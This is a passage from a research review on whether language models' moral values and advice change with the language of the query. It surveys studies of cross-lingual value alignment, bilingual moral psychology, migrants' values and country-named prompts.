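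Vicario and colleagues compare how far apart two countries are in the surveys and in the model's answers, and count a smaller distance in the model's answers as a loss of diversity. Argentina and Peru share one set of Spanish answers, so the distance between them in the model's answers is always zero, and the study would record a loss there even with a perfect model. Spanish produces 66 such pairs of countries and Arabic 21, together about 2% of all pairs, which is too few to explain the overall result. The design also matches what happens when an Argentine and a Peruvian type the same sentence without naming their country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) instead keeps Argentina, Colombia and Mexico apart by naming the country in the prompt.

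The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries and worse elsewhere. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers in all languages clustered within the range found in Western countries. On tax cheating, fare dodging, benefit fraud and bribery, the model's answers condemned nearly everything in nearly every language, more harshly than people do. The exception was political violence, where the model's answers differed more between countries than people's do, but this category has only one item.

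Vicario and colleagues describe the direction of the errors inconsistently, so it needs checking. They define a deviation as the survey average minus the model's answer. Since a higher rating means more acceptance, a negative deviation should mean that the model is more permissive than the population. They read negative numbers this way for suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, but for homosexuality and the other personal matters they take them to mean that the model is more restrictive than people outside the West.

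That contradicts Vicario and colleagues' own discussion, where they write that the model's answers cluster at Western levels of acceptance and that Western countries are more accepting. If a country averages 2 and the model answers 6, the deviation is −4 and the model is more permissive. So "restrictive" is almost certainly a mistake, and GPT-4o-mini was more liberal on these subjects than most populations outside the West, even in their own languages. Vicario and colleagues compare each country only with answers in its own languages, so their results don't establish $G$ or show whether the model would have been more liberal still in English.

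### Similar verdicts, different manners

If answers in every language cluster in the Western range, a user who switches languages should notice little change on moral questions. Piper (2025) found roughly this in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, a small test for the magazine The Argument. Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey and paid people to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times in each language, including English.

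On most questions the answers were liberal and secular in all six languages. The models strongly disagreed with the view, held by many people around the world, that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument and asked whether it was her fault, every model told her in every language that it was not. In both Arabic and English, ChatGPT advised a parent who wrote "My son says that he is gay. I don't believe in that" to listen with an open mind.

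There were exceptions. DeepSeek reassured an English speaker who wanted to join a protest against new labour laws, but tried to talk a Chinese speaker out of it. ChatGPT encouraged protesters in Chinese too, so the difference probably comes from how DeepSeek trained its model, not from what Chinese speakers value. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which counts against explaining ChatGPT's answers by Chinese culture. Piper takes this as a warning against reading culture into what is often random variation. The test is small, with three tries per question, and could easily miss a moderate shift. The open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, produced more variation than the agree-or-disagree ones.

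Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, looks at real use on a far larger scale. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three versions of Claude and the 20 most common languages on its website. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values each of its replies expressed. A statistical procedure then compressed the labels into four axes, according to which values tended to appear together:

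- deference to the user's wishes versus caution about harm
- warmth versus rigour
- depth versus brevity
- candour about uncertainty versus a polished, confident result

Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

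If people who write in Hindi asked for encouragement more often than people who write in Russian, Claude would look warmer in Hindi without treating anyone differently. Anthropic therefore adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. This removes the most obvious alternative explanations but probably not all of them, since two users with the same task can still write in very different tones. Claude may also label a polite phrase as warmth when a Hindi speaker would find it normal. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

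Anthropic says it doesn't know which features of its training data cause the differences between languages. Training towards consistent values may work less well in languages with less data. Some languages may also have an unusually large share of professional writing, which may carry different values. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, because languages have different conversational norms.

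Piper's and Anthropic's findings are compatible because they concern different parts of an answer. Warmth and rigour are mostly about how a model talks to someone, so a model could be gentler in Hindi than in Russian and still tell both women that the violence was not their fault. Because Anthropic didn't compare Claude with surveys of Hindi or Russian speakers, its data can't show whether the extra warmth in Hindi brings Claude closer to what Hindi speakers value.

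### Movement without a clear direction

The broadest and newest test of whether these shifts follow the speakers is *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 74,000 short texts from 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics. For every combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple classifier learned to tell the texts in favour from those against, then placed the neutral texts on a scale between the two. The average position of the neutral texts, called the "neutral point", shows which way a model leans when it isn't asked to take a side.

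How a user words a request affects the neutral point far more than the language they write it in. Differences between the ten prompts in each set, which varied in genre, angle and word choice, produced 88% of the variation. Of the other 12%, which followed a pattern, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the model. Language therefore mattered much more than the model, but it accounted for only about 7% of all the variation.

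Amayuelas and colleagues found that the effect of language varied by topic, with almost no general lean such as Arabic being more conservative throughout. On gender policies, neutral texts leaned furthest towards the case in favour in Russian, and further in Arabic than in English or Spanish, which is not the order one would expect from the speakers' own views.

For the 11 topics with suitable questions in the World Values Survey, they also correlated the neutral points of the 16 languages with the average views of each language's native speakers. None of the 11 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests, but this is only weak evidence against a link. With 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant even before the correction, so the test would miss a moderate match. The neutral point is also measured relative to the model's own two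 extremes in each language, so the whole scale shifts if, for example, the model's case for gender policies is milder in Arabic than in other languages.

Some of the language effect may come from the translations, since all 11 models saw the same translated phrases. Swapping one word for a near-synonym within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. To explain the whole language effect, translation would have to move the neutral point a good deal more than synonyms do.

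*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) helps explain why some tests find a language effect and others barely do. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may be in a different language from the user's. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it got the story in English and sided with them when it got it in Chinese. To find the cause, Li and colleagues varied the languages of the story and the reasoning separately, so that a model might read English and reason in Chinese. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5.

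This fits what Piper noticed in the chat window, where Claude reasoned in English about questions in other languages and then translated its conclusion. If a model always reasons in English, only the smaller of the two effects remains. Li and colleagues couldn't get two of the models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, to reason in Chinese at all, even with explicit instructions.

On the dilemmas of Chinese origin, the models blamed the narrator in about 30% of cases, compared with 50% in the human verdicts. Moving everything from English into Chinese made most models even more lenient. That would mean $G$ is negative for those dilemmas, because using Chinese took models further from the Chinese verdicts. The human figure is rough, because Li and colleagues derived it from the answer key of a multiple-choice test and discarded many of the original dilemmas. Even so, if using Chinese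 made models judge like Chinese people, we would expect them to blame the narrator more often in Chinese than in English.

How much language matters also seems to depend on the question. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) used European survey questions to test whether a model behaves like one person who speaks many languages or like several monolingual models. Some questions got the same answer in every language, while others got reliably different ones. So a valid test with a handful of questions about equality and violence can find that language hardly matters, even if an equally valid test with a broader set finds that it matters a lot.

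Changing the language changes the places a model mentions, its tone and some of its judgments, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably brings the model closer to the speakers' values. Where researchers have found gains, they are modest and come mainly from tests that also told the model whom to answer for. When only the language changes, the answers may stay the same, move towards the speakers' values or move away from them, and a developer can't tell in advance which will happen.

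### Should a model match its speakers at all?

Whether a model is wrong to give liberal answers in Arabic depends on which of two rival standards it should meet. The first is that answers in a language should match the average values of its speakers, and both Vicario and colleagues and Rystrøm and colleagues measure models this way. The second, which Piper defends, is that a model should express the same values in every language.

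The argument for matching begins with the worry that if a few models with similar moral views advise people all over the world, those views could slowly displace others without anyone arguing for them. Vicario and colleagues raise this worry about public opinion.

A model can express the same values in every language without being culturally neutral. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet 4 and compared its answers with the averages of 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and most weakly with Libya's (0.28). On most items, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the national averages. Pourdavood chose items on which countries disagree sharply, so the results are weak evidence about Claude's values on less divisive subjects.

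There is also a practical argument for matching. If everyone in a town regards a care home as abandonment, a daughter who chooses one for her mother will suffer socially for it, and advice that ignores this is bad. That is a good reason for a model's advice to account for what people around her think, but a weaker reason for it to endorse their view, since the model could describe the neighbours' likely reaction and leave the judgment to her.

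Matching a model to speakers' average view is also a problem because speakers disagree with each other. A person writing in Arabic may be a father who disapproves of his gay son, or may be the son. A model that matched the average view in Jordan would give the son the same disapproval he has presumably heard from everyone else. This would count as a success under the standard, which compares the model with the population rather than the person asking.

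Piper argues that models should keep the same values in every language, partly because some answers are simply right. On this view, a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, and a model that gives this answer in Hindi is correct, not just Western. Piper adds that people who want a sexist AI are free to train one. Piper also likes the idea that people everywhere talk to models within one shared reality.

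Someone who rejects the claim about right answers can still think that language is an arbitrary reason to treat people differently. It would be hard to explain to a woman in Delhi why the advice about her husband depended on whether she typed in Hindi or English. Consistency is also easier to check, because a developer can test whether answers agree across languages without first working out what several hundred million Arabic speakers believe. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that some variation is legitimate, such as a text on public transport mentioning different institutions in Portuguese and in Chinese, but they regard consistency across languages as something developers can train for.

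Constancy is incomplete as a standard because it doesn't specify which values to hold constant. A model that was equally sexist in all six of Piper's languages would meet it. Anyone who defends constancy must therefore also argue for the values themselves, in a way that persuades people who don't already share them.

Some of the evidence, such as the uniform answers in Piper's test, is favorable by the constancy standard but unfavorable by the matching standard. One of the 15 questions was whether society should treat people who dress or identify as the opposite sex like anyone else. When the models answered it at all, they typically agreed strongly, as only 12% of survey respondents do. GPT-4o-mini's answers also fail the matching standard because they cluster in the Western range, but this clustering makes them close to constant.

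Claude's warmth in Hindi is harder to judge under either standard. Even a defender of constant values could accept it if it only reflects how people politely give feedback in Hindi, but if it makes a weak business plan sound promising, Hindi speakers are getting worse service. Judging it under the matching standard would require asking Hindi speakers what they want, which Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know.

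The two sides should agree on other findings. If a model's verdict on a paternity test flips with the language, in a direction that has no known connection to what the speakers think, the model fails by both standards. Even someone fully committed to matching has little reason to rely on the query language to achieve it, because the model has one answer for a given question in Spanish, and no single answer can match the average in both Argentina and Peru.

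## People who use several languages, and people who have migrated

Many people use more than one language. A nurse in Los Angeles whose parents left a village in Oaxaca might write to a chatbot in English at work and in Spanish when she is with her mother. If the model's values depend on the language of the query, she can get different answers about whether her mother should move in with her, even though her circumstances and convictions haven't changed.

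### Why people choose a language for a query

The language people use with an AI can differ from the ones they use elsewhere. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, Papiamentu. Most of the students preferred Papiamentu with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch at university (60%). With AI systems, 67% preferred English, which was not the most preferred language in any other setting. A model that inferred their culture from their English would be relying on a language that few of them prefer with family or friends.

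The subject matters too. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. Papiamentu and Spanish together rose from 15% of messages in the first to 24% in the second, but the rise wasn't statistically significant over the whole group. It was large among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5 (from 3% to 22%) and absent among the 24 who talked to Llama 4 Maverick. The chatbot always opened in English, which may have discouraged some students from using other languages. One student wrote in English about preferring mild, flaky fish, then switched to Dutch when the chatbot asked about seasoning, answering that it was a special family marinade. The student's values probably didn't change between those two messages.

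Other users switch because they think a model is better in English. A Mongolian student interviewed for *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) had switched to English because the answers in Mongolian weren't very good. Japanese students in the same study mostly stayed with Japanese. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2024 logs from 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare in the logs. Early adopters probably know more English than their compatriots. Models have also improved in other languages since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

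The belief that English works better can also be wrong. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular local situations, reports 36.4% accuracy on questions translated into English and about 44.5% on the same questions in their original language.

People who speak several languages sometimes choose one for more mundane reasons. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) tested a tool that helps non-native speakers in live conversations, and one participant typed Chinese whenever the English words were too long. An employee may write in English because the document on the screen is in English. A teenager may avoid a language that a parent looking over their shoulder can read.

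Few of these reasons have much to do with values. Choosing English could still be indirectly informative, since Mongolians who can write in English are probably younger and more educated than average. But that would make English a sign of education in Mongolia rather than of American or British culture.

### The same-person test

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, come close to showing how a change of language affects personal advice. They translated 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum into 12 other languages. Eight models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and "redirection", which includes mediation and compromise. The models chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in English and 28.8% in the other languages, while redirection rose from 52.0% to 57.6%.

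So on average, the models' advice on what to do changed for at least one question in twenty. The true share could be much higher, because the totals stay the same if ten questions switch from confrontation to redirection and ten others switch the other way. When Won and Hu told the models, in English, to answer as a native speaker of the other language, confrontation fell by only about a third as much, so most of the drop appeared only when the models worked in the language itself.

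A simple test for a product is to ask the same question twice on behalf of the same person, once in each language, and compare the recommendations. Models also contradict themselves within one language, so the test has to subtract that:

$$E = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the share of questions on which the answers in two languages give conflicting advice, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the share on which two answers in the same language conflict, averaged over both languages. Suppose the nurse gets conflicting advice on 12 of 100 questions when she asks each one twice in the same language, and on 20 when she asks each one once in each language. Then $E$ is 8 percentage points, which is the part of the conflict due to the change of language.

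Some differences between the answers should not count as conflicts. The Spanish answer can be more formal or warmer than the English one. It can also use shorter sentences if Spanish is her weaker language, since second-language listeners are slower to anticipate what comes next, according to research reviewed in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025). But the facts about her mother's medication should be the same, and so should the cost of a care home, because she lives in Los Angeles whichever language she types in. The recommendation should also be the same, including the weight it gives to duty and to her own career.

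The exception is when the language is part of the problem. If the nurse wants help telling her mother about the care home, they will talk in Spanish, and a sentence that sounds kind in English may sound cold in Spanish. One of Won and Hu's questions is about a boyfriend who answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that expressed hope he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. If the couple speak Korean to each other, this soft wording may simply be good Korean. But the language of the query is a poor reason to change the advice on whether to raise the complaint at all.

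Won and Hu say that their results describe models and not language communities. They had no bilingual people judge the two versions, so it is unknown which answer a bilingual person would endorse.

### Whether bilinguals change with the language

The best objection to the same-person test is that people's own values might change with the language they use. If the nurse gives more weight to family duty when she thinks in Spanish, a model that does the same could be reflecting her values rather than stereotyping her.

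In what psychologists call cultural frame switching, people who know two cultures interpret things through one or the other, depending on the cues around them. Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Multicultural Minds*, argue that a piece of cultural knowledge guides thinking only when it comes readily to mind. In their best-known experiments, Hong Kong students looked at Chinese or American symbols and then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen Chinese symbols put more weight on outside causes, such as pressure from the group, than those who had seen American ones. This is evidence that cues matter, but these experiments didn't test whether language has the same effect as pictures, or whether cues also change people's values.

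Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006), in *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, did test language. They first compared people in the United States and Mexico who spoke only one language, to predict what differences they would find. They then tested three samples of Spanish-English bilinguals in both languages. The 225 bilinguals scored as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish, according to Scientific American, where Ramírez-Esparza called the changes modest. Making the predictions first is a strength of the design, but personality traits aren't values either. The nurse could describe herself as more outgoing in English and hold the same view of care homes in both languages.

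The effect may also be limited to some bilinguals. Language Log's *Language and personality* quotes three studies in which language triggered a switch only in bicultural people, who had absorbed both cultures as well as both languages. The same sentence could be typed by the nurse, who may well be bicultural, or by somebody who learned Spanish at school in Ohio, who probably isn't.

Anne-Wil Harzing's *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (2005) deals more directly with values. Harzing gave students in 24 countries a questionnaire that included questions on cultural values. Half the students in each country got it in English and half in their own language. Answers differed less between countries when the questionnaire was in English.

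One explanation is that using English moved the students towards the values of English-speaking countries. Another is that people answer more cautiously in a foreign language. In a later study of 26 countries, Harzing found that respondents chose the middle of the scale more often in English and the extremes more often in their native language. That alone would shrink the differences between countries. If two countries average 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale in their own languages, and each moves one point towards the middle in English, the gap halves from 4 to 2 even though nobody's values have changed.

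### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

A second line of research concerns whether people are using their native language or a foreign one. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a small train from killing five people is to push a heavy man off a bridge in front of it. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives.

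In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. The second experiment had 725 participants, some of them native English speakers with Spanish as a foreign language and the others native Spanish speakers with English as a foreign language.

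| | Would push, dilemma in English | Would push, dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

The responses depended almost entirely on whether the language was foreign to the reader. English moved the two groups in opposite directions, whereas if each language brought its culture's morals with it, English should have moved both the same way. With the two groups weighted equally, the average was 32.5% in English and 29.5% in Spanish, a difference of 3 points. It was 18.5% in a native language and 43.5% in a foreign one, a difference of 25 points.

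Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. In support of this, they found no effect on a less emotional version, in which one pulls a switch to divert the train onto a track with one man on it. About 80% would pull the switch in either language. This also suggests that people don't answer at random in a foreign language, since random answers would have moved the 80% towards 50%. The effect on the footbridge dilemma was smaller for people who knew the foreign language better (20 points, against 32 for the less proficient).

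In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern of choices, but disagreed about the cause. The foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas, though judgments changed in only one, and the weaker emotions didn't account for that change. Results from further scenarios suggested that the effect appears when an action breaks a social or moral norm. They propose that people have less access to their knowledge of norms when using a foreign language.

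The effect is probably also much smaller than the first studies suggested. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found the effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual benchmark for a small effect. A small effect by that benchmark would raise 18% to roughly 25%, far below the 44% in Costa and colleagues' second experiment.

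*Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the finding about foreign languages to regional ones. (A deontological judgment follows rules such as "do not kill" regardless of the outcome.) *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* reports that bilinguals' responses depend on which of their languages is dominant, even if they learned both early. For many children of migrants, the less dominant language is the one their parents speak.

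### Should a model follow the shift?

These experiments show that people's answers can change with the language they use, but not that their values change. People hold a value across situations and would use it to judge their own earlier answers. If Geipel and colleagues are right, people answering in a foreign language still hold the norm against killing but think of it less readily. An AI would then serve them better by reminding them of the norm than by imitating the lapse.

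Models show a loosely similar pattern. When Li and colleagues switched moral dilemmas between English and Chinese, the models' verdicts became harsher or more lenient, but the moral considerations that most influenced those verdicts stayed much the same (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Li and colleagues compare this pattern to that of bilingual people, but call the comparison imperfect.

A developer couldn't make a model copy these human shifts using the query language alone. To reproduce Costa and colleagues' results, the model would have to endorse sacrificing the man more often when an American writes in Spanish than when a Spaniard does. Reproducing frame switching would require information about whether the user is bicultural.

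A model may also count the shift twice. If the nurse does think more about duty in Spanish, what she mentions in her question and what she leaves out will probably already reflect that. If the model then gives duty extra weight because she wrote in Spanish, it pushes her further toward duty than the change of language did.

She also has to make a single decision about whether her mother moves in or lives in a care home, whichever language she asks in. If the two languages bring different considerations to mind, the most useful answer in either one would include both sets.

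### Migrants between two countries

Migrants often keep a language while living among people who speak another. If they also keep the values of the place they left, the same answer would suit an Arabic speaker in Stockholm and one in Amman, but if they have adopted the values of the people around them, the model would do better to rely on where they live than on their language.

In *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures*, Norris and Inglehart (2012) used the World Values Survey to compare Muslim migrants in Western countries with the populations of 20 mainly Muslim countries and 22 Western ones. On average, the migrants' basic social values fell roughly midway between those of the two groups of countries. Norris and Inglehart read this as a sign that migrants gradually absorb much of the culture around them.

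Suppose that on a ten-point question the country of origin averages 2, the country of residence 8 and the migrants 5. A model that infers migrants' values from their language will guess three points too low on average, and one that uses their country of residence will guess three points too high. Guessing 5 would match the average but could still be wrong for almost every migrant, because the average can come from one group near 2 and another near 8. Some of the migrants' difference from their country of origin may also predate the move, since people who emigrate aren't a random sample of their compatriots. The study covers Muslims in the West, so Mexicans in California or Indians in Dubai may not fall midway between their two countries.

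*Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2011) found that immigrants' views on whether the state should redistribute income follow the average view in their country of birth, and that this link remains strong among their children. *Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019) looked at later generations of European immigrants to the United States. Some attitudes, such as those on cooperation and children's independence, moved towards the American norm fairly quickly, while deep religious convictions, some family and moral values, and political orientation moved very slowly. The paper also found that studies which stop at the second generation overstate how persistent inherited values are.

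A person whose grandparents migrated can share the religious views common in their grandparents' country and their neighbours' views on raising children. Language is a bad guide to this mixture, partly because families often lose a language sooner than they lose their convictions. A granddaughter who writes only in English may have kept her grandparents' faith, and nothing in her query to an AI would show it.

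The country of origin also changes after people leave. Someone who left Nairobi in 2013, before Kenyan opposition to divorce halved, may remember a much stricter country than today's Kenya, and an AI can't tell from the language of a query when the user left.

Heritage speakers are people who grew up with a family language at home while another language dominated outside. Knoeferle and colleagues describe an experiment on people of Vietnamese background in Germany which suggests that heritage speakers don't switch cleanly between the two. Vietnamese has separate verbs for wearing a shirt and wearing earrings, while German uses *tragen* for both. When heritage speakers heard a Vietnamese sentence with one of the verbs, pictures of things that fit only the German verb distracted them, so their German was active while they listened to Vietnamese. The experiment concerns words rather than convictions,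 but it counts against the idea that a Vietnamese query comes from a purely Vietnamese part of someone's mind.

Migrants also need answers that reflect the laws and public rules of the place where they live. A model that infers these from the query language can get them wrong, with more serious consequences.

### Communities that borders divide

Some communities span several countries without anyone having migrated, because states drew borders through the places where they live. Sun, Chen and Jiang (*Knowing Is Not Telling*, 2026) studied how models describe nine such communities along China's border with mainland Southeast Asia, including the Hani in China, known in Thailand as the Akha. The researchers put 11 open questions about each community to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in English and in Chinese. They used separate yes-or-no questions to test each model's knowledge of the ties across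 the border.

One study uses the term "identity ossification" for AI answers that turn a cross-border identity into a single national one, for example by presenting a community mainly as one of China's official minorities. About a third of the 396 answers did this in at least one of five ways. The rate ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English to 62.6% for DeepSeek in Chinese, and was higher in Chinese than in English for both models. A further check on three other models found the same difference.

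Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models got 316 of the 396 yes-or-no questions right, but their open answers scored hardly higher on average when they got the yes-or-no question right (8.50 out of 12) than when they got it wrong (8.35). In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani and the Akha share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection in an open answer about that culture.

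Sun and colleagues accept that the difference between English and Chinese may arise partly because China officially recognises all nine communities as ethnic groups, which gives Chinese a ready-made national label for each. Another model did most of the scoring, although it agreed fairly well with annotators who had ties to the communities. The study also leaves out the languages that many of these people would use. An Akha student in Thailand, for example, would more likely write in Thai or Akha than in Chinese or English.

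Sun and colleagues studied descriptions, so their results can't show whether a model's advice would change too. But they show a problem with treating cultures as countries. This shortcut requires assigning each user to a national population, and every national population leaves out some of the people the Akha student may regard as her own.

### Questions that mix languages

When a user mixes Korean and English in one sentence, an AI that infers culture from language could infer either of two cultures. How often users mix languages depends on the task. In Bush and colleagues' conversations, only 2% to 3% of messages contained more than one language. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant*, where participants typed rough notes for something they were about to say, 23 of the 34 inputs that explained a decision mixed English with the participant's native language.

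Existing tests measure how well models handle input that mixes languages. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that performance fell by about 11% on average across 16 language pairs when questions mixed two languages. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, studied which language a model replies in. Users stated the language they wanted in only 45 of 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, so the model usually has to guess.

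Models often answer mixed-language prompts in the wrong language, mostly by not using English when they should. When Oh and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 English questions containing a few Chinese phrases, it answered in English only 8.8% of the time. When the phrases were Korean, the models' choice of language followed superficial features, such as the share of Korean letters in the prompt and the language of its last word. When the prompt named the language to use, the models almost always used it.

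None of this measures values, but it suggests how mixing languages could affect them. Li and colleagues found that the language a model reasons in can change its moral verdict. If the last word of a prompt can change the language of the reply, it might also change the language of the reasoning, and then the advice. The nurse could get a different answer about her mother because she ended an English sentence with *mi mamá*. This is a guess, but a small extension of the same-person test could check it by asking each question in English, in Spanish and in a mixture of the two, and seeing whether the mixture gets the English advice, the Spanish advice or something else.

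## Adapting to the country a user names

When a Spanish speaker adds "I live in Peru" to a question, the model no longer has to infer which population the user belongs to. Researchers can test whether its answers then get closer to that population's values. Answers that do get closer may still not suit that particular user.

### Separating the language from the country

To find out which signal a model responds to, researchers ask the same question in four versions: in English or the local language, and with or without a sentence that names the country. Take a survey question with a ten-point scale on which the people of some country average 3. A model's answers might look like this:

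| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 5 |
| Local language | 7 | 5 |

Switching to the local language brings this model one point closer to the country's average, and naming the country in English brings it three points closer. Once the prompt names the country, switching languages adds nothing. A researcher who compared only an English prompt that doesn't name the country with a local-language prompt that does could easily attribute the three-point gain to the language.

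*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tests more combinations, using English and Chinese prompts, each with an American label, a Chinese label or no label. This adds mismatched cases, such as an American who writes in Chinese.

### Survey questions

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence that models can adapt to a country named in the prompt. By default, five models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but their answers could reproduce real cultural differences when English prompts named another country.

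In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) also varied the language of the prompts. They asked ten models 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's survey and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers. Each language stood for one country, such as Hindi for India. In some prompts they told the model to reply from the perspective of "a human", and in others from that of, say, a Brazilian person.

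One of their measures takes 23 of the World Values Survey questions and correlates a model's answers with a country's averages. They have no separate condition for plain English, but their "human" prompts for the United States were in English and named no country. Comparing those answers with every other country's averages fills the missing cell. These are the resulting correlations, averaged over the ten models and the ten countries other than the United States:

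| | "A human" | Nationality named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Local language | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Using the local language alone raised the correlation by 0.09, naming the nationality in English raised it by 0.17, and doing both raised it by 0.19. On average, then, using a language brought these models closer to its speakers, but only about half as much as naming the nationality did. The effect also varied by language. Hindi raised the match with India from −0.03 to 0.25, while Russian lowered the match with Russia from 0.30 to 0.23.

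Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also checked, question by question, whether a model's answers differ between countries in the way people's answers do. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 for the local language alone, 0.38 for the local language with the nationality, and 0.44 for English with the nationality. On Hofstede's dimensions, the correlations were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. By this measure, adding the local language to the nationality made the match worse. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn argue that this is because most of the variation that comes from language is unrelated to how people differ, so it obscures the useful signal from the nationality.

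This is more surprising because the local-language prompts had an advantage. They used the official survey translations where these existed, and some of those differ slightly in meaning from the English. For instance, the German version of "having casual sex", which German respondents had answered, specifies frequently changing partners, but the English prompts did not.

Even when the prompt named a nationality, most answers stayed close to the views of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' views and at 0.72 with Americans'. When asked in English to answer as an Arab, the models gave answers closer to the views of Iranians (0.67) than to those of Egyptians (0.48), the benchmark, although most Iranians aren't Arabs. On homosexuality, the models' average rating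 for Turkey across all prompts was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 2.1 among Turkish respondents.

These models date from around 2024, and newer ones may follow a country label more closely.

### Requests for advice

People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used ten personal dilemmas instead. In one, similar to the question about the widowed mother, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

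| | No country named | "I am from [country]" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 (United States only) | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Naming the country made the advice more collectivist in either language. Once the prompt named the country, using the local language made almost no difference on average, but it made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist.

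GPT-5.4's advice moved by 0.09 points in the same direction as Gemini's, which could be due to chance. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. That seems too strong, because 0.09 isn't far from 0.14, and the results for Claude and Gemini (p = 0.017 and 0.034) may not remain significant after correcting for three tests. At most, the language has a small effect whose direction depends on the model.

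The top-left cell is the weakest part of the design. Jeripity Venkata ran the plain English prompts only for the United States, as a baseline, so that cell has 30 replies while each of the others has 270. The replies could reasonably be reused for other countries, since the prompts name no country, but their scores may not carry over. The scoring instructions told the judges where the user came from, and a judge could score the same reply differently for an American and an Indian. Part of the drop from 4.23 to 3.71 might therefore come from the judges.

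Nigeria's local language in the study is English, so its prompts without a country had the same wording as the American ones. The replies to these prompts averaged 4.17 when the judges thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.78. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the added sentence explains most of the drop, at least for Nigeria.

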